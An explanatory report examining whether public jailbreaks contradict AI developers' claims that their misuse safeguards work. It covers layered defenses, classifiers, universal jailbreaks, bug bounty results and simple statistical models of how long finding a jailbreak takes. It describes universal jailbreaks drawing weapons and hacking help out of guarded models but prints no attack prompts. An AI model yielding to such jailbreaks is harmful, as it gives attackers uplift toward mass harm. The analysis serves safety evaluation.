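# Do Publicly Found Jailbreaks Refute Claims That AI Misuse Safeguards Work?

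## What are misuse safeguards, and what is a universal jailbreak?

Misuse safeguards are measures meant to stop people from getting dangerous help from an AI model, such as advice on making a biological weapon or breaking into a bank's network. AI companies train their models to refuse such requests, run software that blocks dangerous answers, review past conversations and restrict who may use the most sensitive abilities. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these measures. Security researchers, government testers and ordinary users continue to find jailbreaks, while the companies say that their safeguards work.

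In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a safety document with a new family of models, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In it, OpenAI calls the models' safeguards its most robust yet and judges them good enough for general release. It also reports that in every round of testing, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found jailbreaks that opened up a wide range of hacking help, and that UK AISI expects to find similar ones again. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, and released the models.

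Perhaps the safeguards failed and OpenAI went ahead anyway. Or perhaps OpenAI never claimed they were unbreakable, in which case UK AISI's result does not contradict what OpenAI said. To choose between these readings, we need to know what the safeguards are, what kind of jailbreak the testers found, and what a company commits to when it calls its safeguards sufficient.

### The layers a request passes through

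OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put several safeguards in sequence so that one failure does not by itself lead to harm. Engineers call this defense in depth.

The first safeguard is the model's own training to decline dangerous requests, which works much of the time. On OpenAI's test set of severe biological requests, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (95.8%). Refusal training works far less well against someone who knows how to get around it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a 2024 version of Claude, on its own, blocked 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts included many of the strongest attacks then in use, so the 14% measures resistance to skilled attackers, not the share of dangerous requests that Claude refused in daily use.

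The next layer is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. To build one, Anthropic lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content (recipes for mustard are fine, recipes for mustard gas are not), has Claude generate many example requests and answers of each kind, and trains the classifier on them. Adding classifiers cut the success rate of those 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. OpenAI uses two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology or hacking, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether to block the answer. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, and can halt an answer midway.

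Classifiers miss things too. On a deliberately hard test set, OpenAI's whole system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the dangerous cyber cases, so roughly one cyber case in five got through. A developer could make its classifiers stricter, but they would then block more harmless questions, and bigger classifiers cost more computing power. Anthropic's first prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company explains that its production classifiers were smaller than the ones outsiders had attacked in its public tests, and that it aimed for fewer false alarms, so the deployed system might prove less robust. (On a replay of earlier attacks the new version actually did better than an older one, blocking 98.3% against 93.1%, but old attacks are the easy case.)

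After a conversation ends, developers can check it again with slower, more powerful classifiers, since no user is waiting for the result. OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. The user already has the answer by then, but the developer learns that a jailbreak is in circulation and which account used it.

OpenAI may also restrict, suspend or ban users who repeatedly set off its monitors. It admits that this is a coarse tool, because network defenders and attackers ask for much the same help. Attackers using another company's app are also harder to single out. OpenAI lets business customers tag each of their users with an identifier, but the tag is optional.

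Under vetted access, the developer withholds the most sensitive abilities from the public but offers them to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI runs such programs for cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic exempts some manually vetted customers from its classifiers. OpenAI recently released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. This layer fails if an impostor passes the vetting or someone steals a trusted customer's access key.

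Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards is not a reliable way to estimate how well they stop a jailbreaker together. If Sol's training lets through 5.7% of severe biological requests and the monitors miss 5.2%, multiplying suggests that about 3 requests in 1,000 get past both. The two figures come from different test sets, so the product is only an illustration. More seriously, multiplying assumes that the layers fail independently. OpenAI tries to make them independent by training refusals separately from the classifiers, but a jailbreaker doesn't pick requests at random. She keeps looking for one prompt that defeats all the layers, and an average over test prompts is a poor guide to how long that search will take.

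### Uplift

Blocking an answer only matters if the answer would have helped an attacker. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the baseline, meaning the tools and information they already have.

For example, someone who has never made croissants can find a recipe in a cookbook, so a model that supplies one gives her almost no uplift. The model gives her much more if it can tell from a photograph of her flat, greasy croissants that the butter was too warm, since people normally learn that from a teacher or from many ruined batches. A professional baker already knows this, so the model would give him uplift only if it helped him make a pastry that nobody has made before.

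OpenAI makes the same distinction for biological weapons. Novice uplift means helping an unskilled person create a known threat, and OpenAI hypothesizes that hands-on laboratory skill and troubleshooting are a main obstacle for such a person. The expert uplift that most concerns OpenAI is help developing a dangerous new threat. Some people are experts in one relevant skill and novices in another. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI with the biological content filters off, concluded that the model could substantially help some actors, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.

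The size of the uplift also depends on the baseline. In February 2025 Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks. Three months later it measured harm relative to what attackers could do with only the sort of tools available in 2023. The same answer would count as less uplift against a later baseline that included other companies' current models.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

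A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests without the attacker having to redesign it for each one, whereas a narrow jailbreak works on only one or a few. Some jailbreaks produce only vague or faulty answers, so Anthropic cares most about what it calls highly effective universal jailbreaks, which also leave the model's abilities largely intact.

OpenAI measured both properties on the best universal jailbreak its automated search found. With the safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10% of the tasks with the jailbreak, and 0% after further fixes.

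Both properties are matters of degree. Anthropic describes a continuous spectrum, and in its 2025 public challenge it had to rule on one entry it considered borderline universal.

Universality matters because the harms that developers worry about most take many steps. Anthropic expects a non-expert trying to build a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. OpenAI says meaningful help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, in which the model tries something, looks at the result and tries again. An attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak only once, but an attacker with only narrow jailbreaks must keep finding new ones, and OpenAI argues that the effort required then rises exponentially.

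Whether it does depends on what happens after a block. Suppose an attack takes 50 turns and a narrow jailbreak works on each turn 90% of the time. If the attacker can retry a blocked turn, he needs about 56 tries on average, and the safeguards have hardly slowed him. If every block sends him back to the beginning, he needs about 1,900. So OpenAI's "exponentially" is right only where a block has lasting consequences, such as when the system ends the session or the company bans the account. The case for worrying less about narrow jailbreaks therefore relies on the monitoring and account layers.

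It also depends on the assumption that the harm requires sustained help from the model. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan from a model in one short session and then carry it out alone over a longer period. It considers this less likely than misuse that relies on extended help and provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis, but it concedes that its protection against them is weaker. One narrow jailbreak could be enough for a threat of that kind.

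### Why developers claim that their safeguards work

An efficacy claim is a developer's statement that its safeguards limit misuse enough for it to release the model. Developers make these claims because their own policies require them. Each company has defined levels of dangerous capability, called capability thresholds, and has committed not to release a model that reaches a threshold unless it has matching safeguards.

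Anthropic's relevant threshold is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model past such a threshold once it had put in place its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. The ASL-3 standard requires protection that is robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and expressly said that safeguards need not be 100% effective. Anthropic was interpreting its own rule, which was part of what Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework. It rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026.

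OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. In biology, these correspond roughly to the novice and expert uplift described above. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice, and Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human involved. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in both biology and cybersecurity, so it could not have released them without an efficacy claim. OpenAI designated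 a model as Critical for the first time on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*.

An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decides, so the word "sufficiently" leaves a good deal to the company's judgment. The wording may also change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026.

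A safety case is a more formal way to defend such a judgment. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because the argument states each premise, a critic can identify which ones a new finding undermines. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" in a statement about training quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

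### Who finds jailbreaks

Invited bounty hunters are paid to find jailbreaks and must follow rules. Anthropic's bounty program pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons safeguards, with higher payments for jailbreaks that work on more questions and yield better answers. The hunters report what they find to the company, which can fix the problem before others learn of it.

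In an open challenge, anyone may try to break the safeguards. Anthropic ran one for a week in February 2025, and two features made it easier than a real attack. Participants got feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful, which a real attacker could learn only by trying out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged, whereas on a live product it could have updated them as attacks came in.

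Government testers get even more help. OpenAI showed UK AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that judges answers, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Four private testing firms had similar access to the judging model and the verdicts. Ordinary attackers see none of this, so a jailbreak that UK AISI finds quickly might take them much longer to find, though the testers' results alone don't show how much longer.

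Rival companies have skilled staff and can attack with strong models of their own. They also have a commercial incentive to publicize what they find, which is a reason to check their reports carefully but not to dismiss them.

Other people attack a model after launch. For example, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was the subject of a jailbreak report after its release. These people face all the layers of the deployed system and work without a grader, so their situation is closest to a real attacker's. Some post the jailbreaks they find, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for them.

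Someone who found a universal jailbreak and wanted to misuse it would tell nobody. Anthropic considers this danger small because it could block the jailbreak once bounty hunters, other testers or people who post jailbreaks publicly found it too, so a malicious finder would have to be well ahead of all of them. This argument depends on many people actively looking for jailbreaks and reporting what they find. Anthropic therefore said it would track how many people were working on its bounty and look for signs that a universal jailbreak was worth more on the black market than the company was paying.

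## Which safeguard claims can a jailbreak contradict?

A developer that says its safeguards work may be making any of five claims. A single jailbreak can refute one of them outright and have almost no bearing on another.

1. The existence claim: no universal jailbreak exists for the model.
2. The testing claim: testers found no universal jailbreak in a stated amount of testing.
3. The cost claim: finding one takes more than a stated amount of skilled time or money.
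4. The response claim: if someone finds one, the developer will notice and block it quickly.
5. The risk claim: the residual risk, meaning the risk of harm that remains with the safeguards in place, stays below a threshold.

The risk claim matters most to people outside the company because it concerns people getting hurt, but a jailbreak alone rarely shows whether the claim is true.

### Existence and testing

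One working universal jailbreak refutes the claim that no universal jailbreak exists, no matter who found it or how long the search took. A narrow jailbreak doesn't refute it, and neither does a prompt that gets past the classifiers but returns vague or wrong answers. But nobody seems to make this claim. Anthropic expressly declined to promise 100% effectiveness, and OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model. So the news that someone jailbroke GPT-5.6 doesn't by itself contradict anything OpenAI said, although it may surprise a customer who took "most robust yet" to mean unbreakable.

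A testing claim describes a past test. Anthropic reports that 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours attacking a model guarded by early classifiers. It says none of them found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the target questions. That statement would still be true if somebody found such a jailbreak tomorrow. To contradict it, a critic would have to show that one of the 405 found one and the graders missed it, or that Anthropic overcounted the hours. A critic could also dispute the definition and count jailbreaks that give less detail or work on fewer questions.

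A later jailbreak can contradict the conclusion that people draw from the record. Suppose that every hour of testing has the same small chance of success, and that finding a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours on average. Then 3,000 hours of testing would fail to find one about 5% of the time. So 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are decent evidence that the average is above 1,000 hours for those testers and that system. Anthropic itself gives two reasons why the result might not carry over to other cases: some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, and jailbreakers, who had little practice against classifiers at the time, will probably adapt.

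OpenAI can't make a testing claim of this kind for GPT-5.6 because its own automated search, which used over 700,000 hours of AI chip time, found universal jailbreaks, and so did UK AISI. OpenAI instead reports how it responded to them.

### Cost

The efficacy claim in Anthropic's ASL-3 report is about how difficult jailbreaking is. According to Anthropic, attackers now find it "significantly more difficult" to "develop or obtain universal jailbreaks" that draw weapons information out of the protected models than they did when Anthropic made its commitment. It says universal jailbreaks were widely accessible then and almost anyone could use them.

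Anthropic's sentence sets a low bar. A universal jailbreak that takes a professional a week to find would contradict a claim that finding one takes 1,000 hours. It would still be consistent with Anthropic's sentence, because a week of expert work is much harder than copying a prompt from a forum. To contradict the sentence, someone would have to show that universal jailbreaks are again easy to get and use.

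The words "or obtain" add a second claim. Suppose a team finds a jailbreak after 5,000 hours and posts it online. The jailbreak was hard to develop, as Anthropic said, but everyone else can obtain it in a few minutes until Anthropic blocks it. During that time, the claim about obtaining jailbreaks is false.

OpenAI's corresponding claim for GPT-5.6 is that it invests in safeguards so that attackers would need "considerable time and effort" to discover a universal jailbreak. This is a goal, and OpenAI never stated how long an ordinary attacker should need. UK AISI's testers often needed only hours, but this doesn't clearly contradict the claim, because OpenAI can attribute their speed to their expertise and their access to parts of the system that attackers can't see.

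A cost claim is much easier to test if it includes a number. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If either company had claimed that this would cost $10,000, FAR.AI's result would have contradicted it. FAR.AI did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in this test, so for those two models the leaderboard supports a testing claim but doesn't show the actual cost.

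Developers also compare their models with earlier ones. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, its successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, "significantly more robust to jailbreaks". One jailbreak of Astra can't contradict that comparison; somebody would have to attack both models equally hard and find that Astra was no harder to break. OpenAI's evidence includes its own cyber jailbreak tests, in which it found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. Such comparisons don't always favor the newer model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting regressions in jailbreak resistance in the two GPT-6.2 models, after which OpenAI adjusted what they refuse.

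### When "jailbroken" supports the claim

In this example with invented numbers, a developer claims that finding a universal jailbreak for its model takes 1,000 expert hours on average, and a critic thinks it takes 10. Both assume that search time follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of success in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the search has already lasted. If the average is m hours, the chance of finding a jailbreak within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/m). An observer who rather trusts the developer puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favor of its figure, a probability of 80%.

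An expert then finds a universal jailbreak within 6 hours. If the developer is right, the probability of this was 1 − e^(−0.006), or about 0.006. If the critic is right, it was 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 0.45. The observer multiplies her odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

4 × 0.006 / 0.45 ≈ 0.053

One quick find has lowered her confidence from 80% to about 5% (odds of 0.053 to 1). The find doesn't strictly refute the developer's figure, since the developer may just have been unlucky, but she would need a good reason to go on believing it.

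Now suppose that the first find comes after 3,000 hours. If the average were 10 hours, as the critic claims, a search that long would be practically impossible (the chance is e^(−300)). Under the developer's figure, the chance of a search lasting at least that long is 5%, which is unremarkable. The observer should be almost certain that the developer is closer to the truth than the critic. Even if the critic had said 300 hours, a first find at 3,000 hours would be about 330 times more likely under the developer's figure. A news report would describe the model as "jailbroken" in both cases.

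The hours also have to include those of everyone who tried. Suppose that 500 experts each spend 6 hours on the model, and one of them posts that she broke it in six hours. Her post is accurate, but the group spent about 3,000 hours in total. The chance that at least one of them would succeed is 95% if the developer is right and nearly 100% if the critic is right, so an observer's confidence in the developer's claim should fall only from 80% to 79%. The observer would learn far more from the number of people who succeeded, which should be about 3 if the developer is right and about 225 if the critic is. A person who posts a jailbreak usually doesn't know how many others tried and gave up.

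Real search times aren't exponentially distributed, because jailbreakers learn as they go and reuse ideas that worked on earlier models. A more realistic distribution would change these figures, but probably not their direction.

### Response

In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic made an unusually testable claim about its response to jailbreaks, forecasting that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It also said that it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days. If each public jailbreak works for 5 days before Anthropic blocks it, the forecast allows a new one every 25 to 50 days, or roughly 7 to 15 a year. Six such jailbreaks in a year would therefore be consistent with the forecast if Anthropic blocked each one that fast, but a single one that worked for four months would contradict it, because it would have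 been available for a third of the year.

The forecast covers only jailbreaks that a person could find with an ordinary web search, so one that circulates privately doesn't count against it, even if more dangerous people have it. A broader claim, that the developer will catch any universal jailbreak, would be false if one turned out to have been in use for months without the developer knowing. But undetected jailbreaks can't be counted, so a developer can at most show how fast it reacted to the ones it heard about and how hard it was looking.

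On the second point, Anthropic has changed how it looks for jailbreaks in use. In 2025 it listed slower checks of past conversations among its methods. In a February 2026 risk report, it says it has since given these checks less emphasis because the results weren't actionable enough. Its response claim now relies more on bounty hunters and on the firms it pays to watch forums and black markets. Even without a new jailbreak, this change is a reason to be somewhat less confident that Anthropic would notice a private one.

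OpenAI says it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them, but it gives no deadline in the GPT-5.6 card. People could fairly criticize a slow fix, but it would not contradict anything OpenAI promised there.

### Residual risk

OpenAI's main claim for GPT-5.6 is a risk claim. It says it has put safeguards in place to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". OpenAI presents this as the safeguards' purpose in the card's introduction, and in a later section says it has determined that they achieve it. Less than two months later, it made almost the same statement about Astra, which it rates as more dangerous. It gives no number for "sufficiently" in either case, and Anthropic doesn't give a number for risk either. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic calls its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible",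 and in 2025 it said that confident quantitative statements about this risk were not yet feasible.

What would a risk claim look like with a number in it? Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, construct one for an imaginary developer, whose central claim is that its AI assistant does not push risk above a threshold T. They estimate yearly risk as

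R = a × D × P

where a is the expected number of attempts to cause large-scale harm, D is the expected damage from a success, and P is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, given how long different attackers are willing to keep trying. They calculate R with the assistant and again without it, and the difference is the uplift.

In this model, safeguards reduce risk by using up attackers' time. If an attacker will spend 60 days on a project and loses 50 of them to jailbreaking, he has the same chance of success as he would after 10 days with an unguarded model. A published universal jailbreak cuts those 50 days to almost nothing. It doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, how much damage a successful attack would do, or how patient the attackers are.

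Whether the risk claim is still true therefore depends on quantities we can't learn from the jailbreak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a jailbreak raises an attempt's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and that the threshold is one additional catastrophe per 100 years. With five attempts a year, the jailbreak adds one catastrophe every 10 years on average, so the risk claim is false for as long as the jailbreak works. With one attempt every 20 years, it adds one every 1,000 years, so the claim is true.

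Whether a jailbreak pushes risk past the threshold also depends on how quickly the developer responds. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats the safeguards completely. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold because attackers need months to finish a project, so a developer that always corrects such problems within one month would stay below it. They describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and note that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

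A developer can derive a prediction from a risk claim only by adding assumptions about who attacks, how skilled they are and what else stops them. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000. Anthropic assumes that attackers need help over weeks or months, and that they want the kinds of weapon its classifiers cover. OpenAI assumes that the groups most likely to attempt a catastrophic cyberattack are short of skill, staff, hardware and money. If a prediction fails, the developer can blame any of these assumptions and still claim that its safeguards were good enough. More generally, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a failed experiment shows that something in a group of hypotheses is wrong, but not which one.

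Claims that safeguards work assume that the safeguards are switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that they hadn't been for some of its traffic. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that an internal setting had disabled the biological classifiers, and the logging of their alerts, on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. This lasted eleven months, affected about 133 million exchanges, and did not involve a jailbreak. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning malicious use, but the company raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

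A developer can sometimes fairly blame a safeguard failure on an assumption that didn't hold. Suppose a trained virologist used a jailbroken Claude to make a weapon. Anthropic could reply that its ASL-3 threshold concerned people with a basic scientific education. That reply would be fair because Anthropic put the threshold in writing beforehand and anyone could check the attacker's training. But Anthropic should then publish a new estimate that covers virologists. It has already made a similar concession about another assumption, saying it is less sure of its protection if an attacker needs only one short session.

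The same reply means that no attack could count against the claim if the developer chooses the assumption after the jailbreak, has no evidence against it except the failed prediction, and doesn't revise its estimate. For example, it might argue that the attacker must have been exceptionally skilled because an ordinary one would have failed. A general appeal to other layers of safeguards has the same weakness. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), if one layer fails, others help prevent harm, limit its consequences or alert the company. Beating one layer doesn't contradict this, but to use it as a defence, OpenAI would need to name the layer that would have stopped the attack and show that it works against an attacker who has got that far.

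Clymer and colleagues partly rule out this defense. They concede that some of their model's assumptions are false, but want every assumption to be conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. They also require testers who are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for. A developer that followed this advice could not blame a surprisingly skilled novice without admitting that its safety case was wrong.

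For GPT-5.6, OpenAI can defend itself fairly well against UK AISI's findings on one kind of harm, but less well on another. The findings undercut the idea that a universal jailbreak takes considerable effort to find. But OpenAI had also given two reasons to doubt that a jailbreak would lead to a catastrophe, and neither depends on how hard jailbreaks are to find. In its tests, the models could not carry out an autonomous attack from start to finish on a well-defended target. It also argued that the likely attackers lack other things they would need.

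They offer much less reassurance about OpenAI's other stated aim, which is to keep moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. OpenAI says its recent models are significantly better at finding and exploiting flaws, potentially at scale against such targets, so preventing these attacks depends mostly on the safeguards. Such people probably couldn't have found UK AISI's jailbreaks themselves, but if someone published a similar one, it would be direct evidence against the risk claim.

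The dependence on assumptions also limits what a developer can conclude from an absence of attacks. Anthropic notes that chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have so far been rare and have caused limited casualties. A year without an AI-assisted attack would therefore be likely even if the safeguards did nothing, so it is very weak evidence that they work.

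## What have bug bounties and public challenges found?

Most published figures on how long people take to find jailbreaks come from bug bounties and public challenges. Anthropic has published far more of these figures than OpenAI, including some that count against its own safeguards, so outsiders depend mostly on Anthropic's account of its own tests.

### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic opened its first bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, offering up to $15,000 for a new one that worked against a safeguard system it had not yet released (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). It received 800 applications, used an older Claude model to score applicants' written answers for skill, effort and ethics, and invited 405 people. Anthropic counts 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

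Over two months, participants in Anthropic's bug bounty tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic graded each answer against a checklist of details that a model without safeguards typically gives. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as an average unguarded answer, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if its answers to all ten questions passed.

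Participants sent in 113 reports, and Anthropic set aside 28 as invalid, off topic or superseded. No report succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Anthropic required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best report succeeded on five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, mostly for these partial successes.

One report did look like a universal jailbreak at first. Anthropic traced it to a bug that let up to 128 more tokens (about a hundred words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer, and excluded the report because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but an attacker benefits whichever component fails. In its ASL-3 report a few months later, Anthropic said it recognizes jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. By that standard, the first bounty arguably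 found one universal jailbreak of the system as a whole.

Anthropic's figure of "more than 3,000 hours" is the low end of its estimate. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic calculated this from usage logs, calibrated with 69 participants' own reports of their hours, and warns that people may have overstated their time.

This was the prototype that was too strict to be practical: it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

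### The open challenge of February 2025

For its public challenge, Anthropic used a redesigned system with far fewer false alarms. From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

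Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. The 339 includes only people who got past the first question, so more people probably tried.

Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one entry, from a team of two, to be universal and a second to be borderline. It ruled that the other two did not meet its criteria, although both drew out detailed answers to every question. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

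Anthropic estimates that all four participants needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. After passing seven questions, each still needed at least three more hours to pass the eighth, which suggests that adapting a jailbreak to a new question took real work. The passing answers earned about 69% of the points that answers from an unguarded model did, though on one of the eight questions the jailbroken answers scored slightly better. Anthropic points out that participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, so we don't know how good their answers could have become.

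Anthropic's later description of these events is confusing. Anthropic wrote in February 2025 that participants had found no universal jailbreak, referring to the first bounty. In January 2026, it wrote that people had found one in "a bug bounty program" for the same generation of classifiers. It didn't name the program but almost certainly meant the open challenge, which had cash prizes and produced exactly one universal jailbreak. The Decoder (2025) quotes Anthropic researcher Jan Leike, who said on 9 February that someone had passed all eight levels but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's final results, four days later, superseded that statement.

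### Anthropic's later bounties

In a third round, Anthropic tested the classifiers it intended to release under its ASL-3 standard. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the classifiers while they ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and closed the bounty on 18 May (Anthropic, 2025). Four days later it started another bounty for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

In its ASL-3 report, published the same month, Anthropic says that its bounty and other testing found several jailbreaking methods, that these methods drew out highly degraded information in most cases, and that it had effective fixes. It doesn't say how many of the methods were universal or how many came from the bounty.

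Anthropic published much better figures in January 2026, in a paper about its next generation of classifiers. It had paid outsiders to attack four systems, with top prizes between $25,000 and $35,000. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it succeeds on more than five of eight questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Safeguards | Model | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that passed on all eight questions |
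| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Classifier that reads questions and answers together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | none with about the same detail as an unguarded model |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | none with half the detail |

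The first row probably includes the May 2025 bounty, since the model is the same, but Anthropic doesn't say so. If the row includes the bounty, up to four of the "several" methods in the ASL-3 report were universal jailbreaks. Either way, the one universal jailbreak that Anthropic mentioned in its January 2026 post is not the only one found against that kind of classifier.

The third row uses a stricter definition of success than the others. Anthropic says that no jailbreak got the system to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. It doesn't say whether any did so with half the detail, which was enough to count in the other rows. It also discloses in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty, using automated tools and substantial effort, found universal jailbreaks for this system, which the bounty missed despite drawing 569,000 queries.

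Anthropic's best result is for the production system, where an estimated 1,736 hours of work produced one high-risk jailbreak, found after 30 hours, and no universal one. Anthropic calls this its strongest robustness so far, and it may be right, but one jailbreak is too few to be sure. If the production system were no better than the last generation, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their checklists, and paid less for jailbreaks that worked on only some questions. The lower payments may have led people to report fewer of these partial jailbreaks.

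Before launching Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic ran an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours, which SecurityWeek reports yielded no universal jailbreaks.

Two programs on HackerOne, which runs bounties for companies, remain open-ended. The first covers biology and, as of March 2026, paid up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and gave participants free access to the latest model with its live classifiers (Anthropic, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). The second began in July 2026, when Anthropic invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned neither a prize nor any results.

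### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar bounties for biological risk since 2025. For ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten of its questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes and also required the winning prompt to avoid setting off OpenAI's moderation. That condition makes the test more realistic, because a real attacker would have to get past the moderation too.

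OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered only the model's use in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app, and had five questions instead of ten. In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a permanent private program, starting with GPT-5.6. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026).

OpenAI doesn't report results in any of these announcements. It might have raised the reward because nobody had won and it wanted people to try harder, or because somebody had won and it wanted to hear about further jailbreaks. The bounties may help OpenAI improve its safeguards, but they give outsiders almost no evidence of how good those safeguards are until OpenAI says how many people took part, for how long and with what success.

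### What zero finds show

If nobody finds a universal jailbreak in T hours of work on a bounty, we can say with 95% confidence that people find them at a rate below 3/T per hour. For 3,000 hours, that limit is about one per 1,000 hours of work.

Using Anthropic's central estimate of 4,720 hours for the first bounty, the limit is one per 1,600 hours. It is one per 580 hours for the production system, which was tested for 1,736 hours, and about one per 330 hours for Fable 5, which was tested for 1,000 hours before launch. If universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 took 500 hours to find on average, a 1,000-hour bounty would still find none about one time in seven.

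The first bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours, and the open challenge produced one in 3,700 hours. These results are compatible with the two systems being equally hard to break. If they were, a single find would have had a 55% chance of coming during the open challenge. Combining the two events gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 1,400 hours, slightly lower than the limit of one per 1,000 hours from the first bounty alone.

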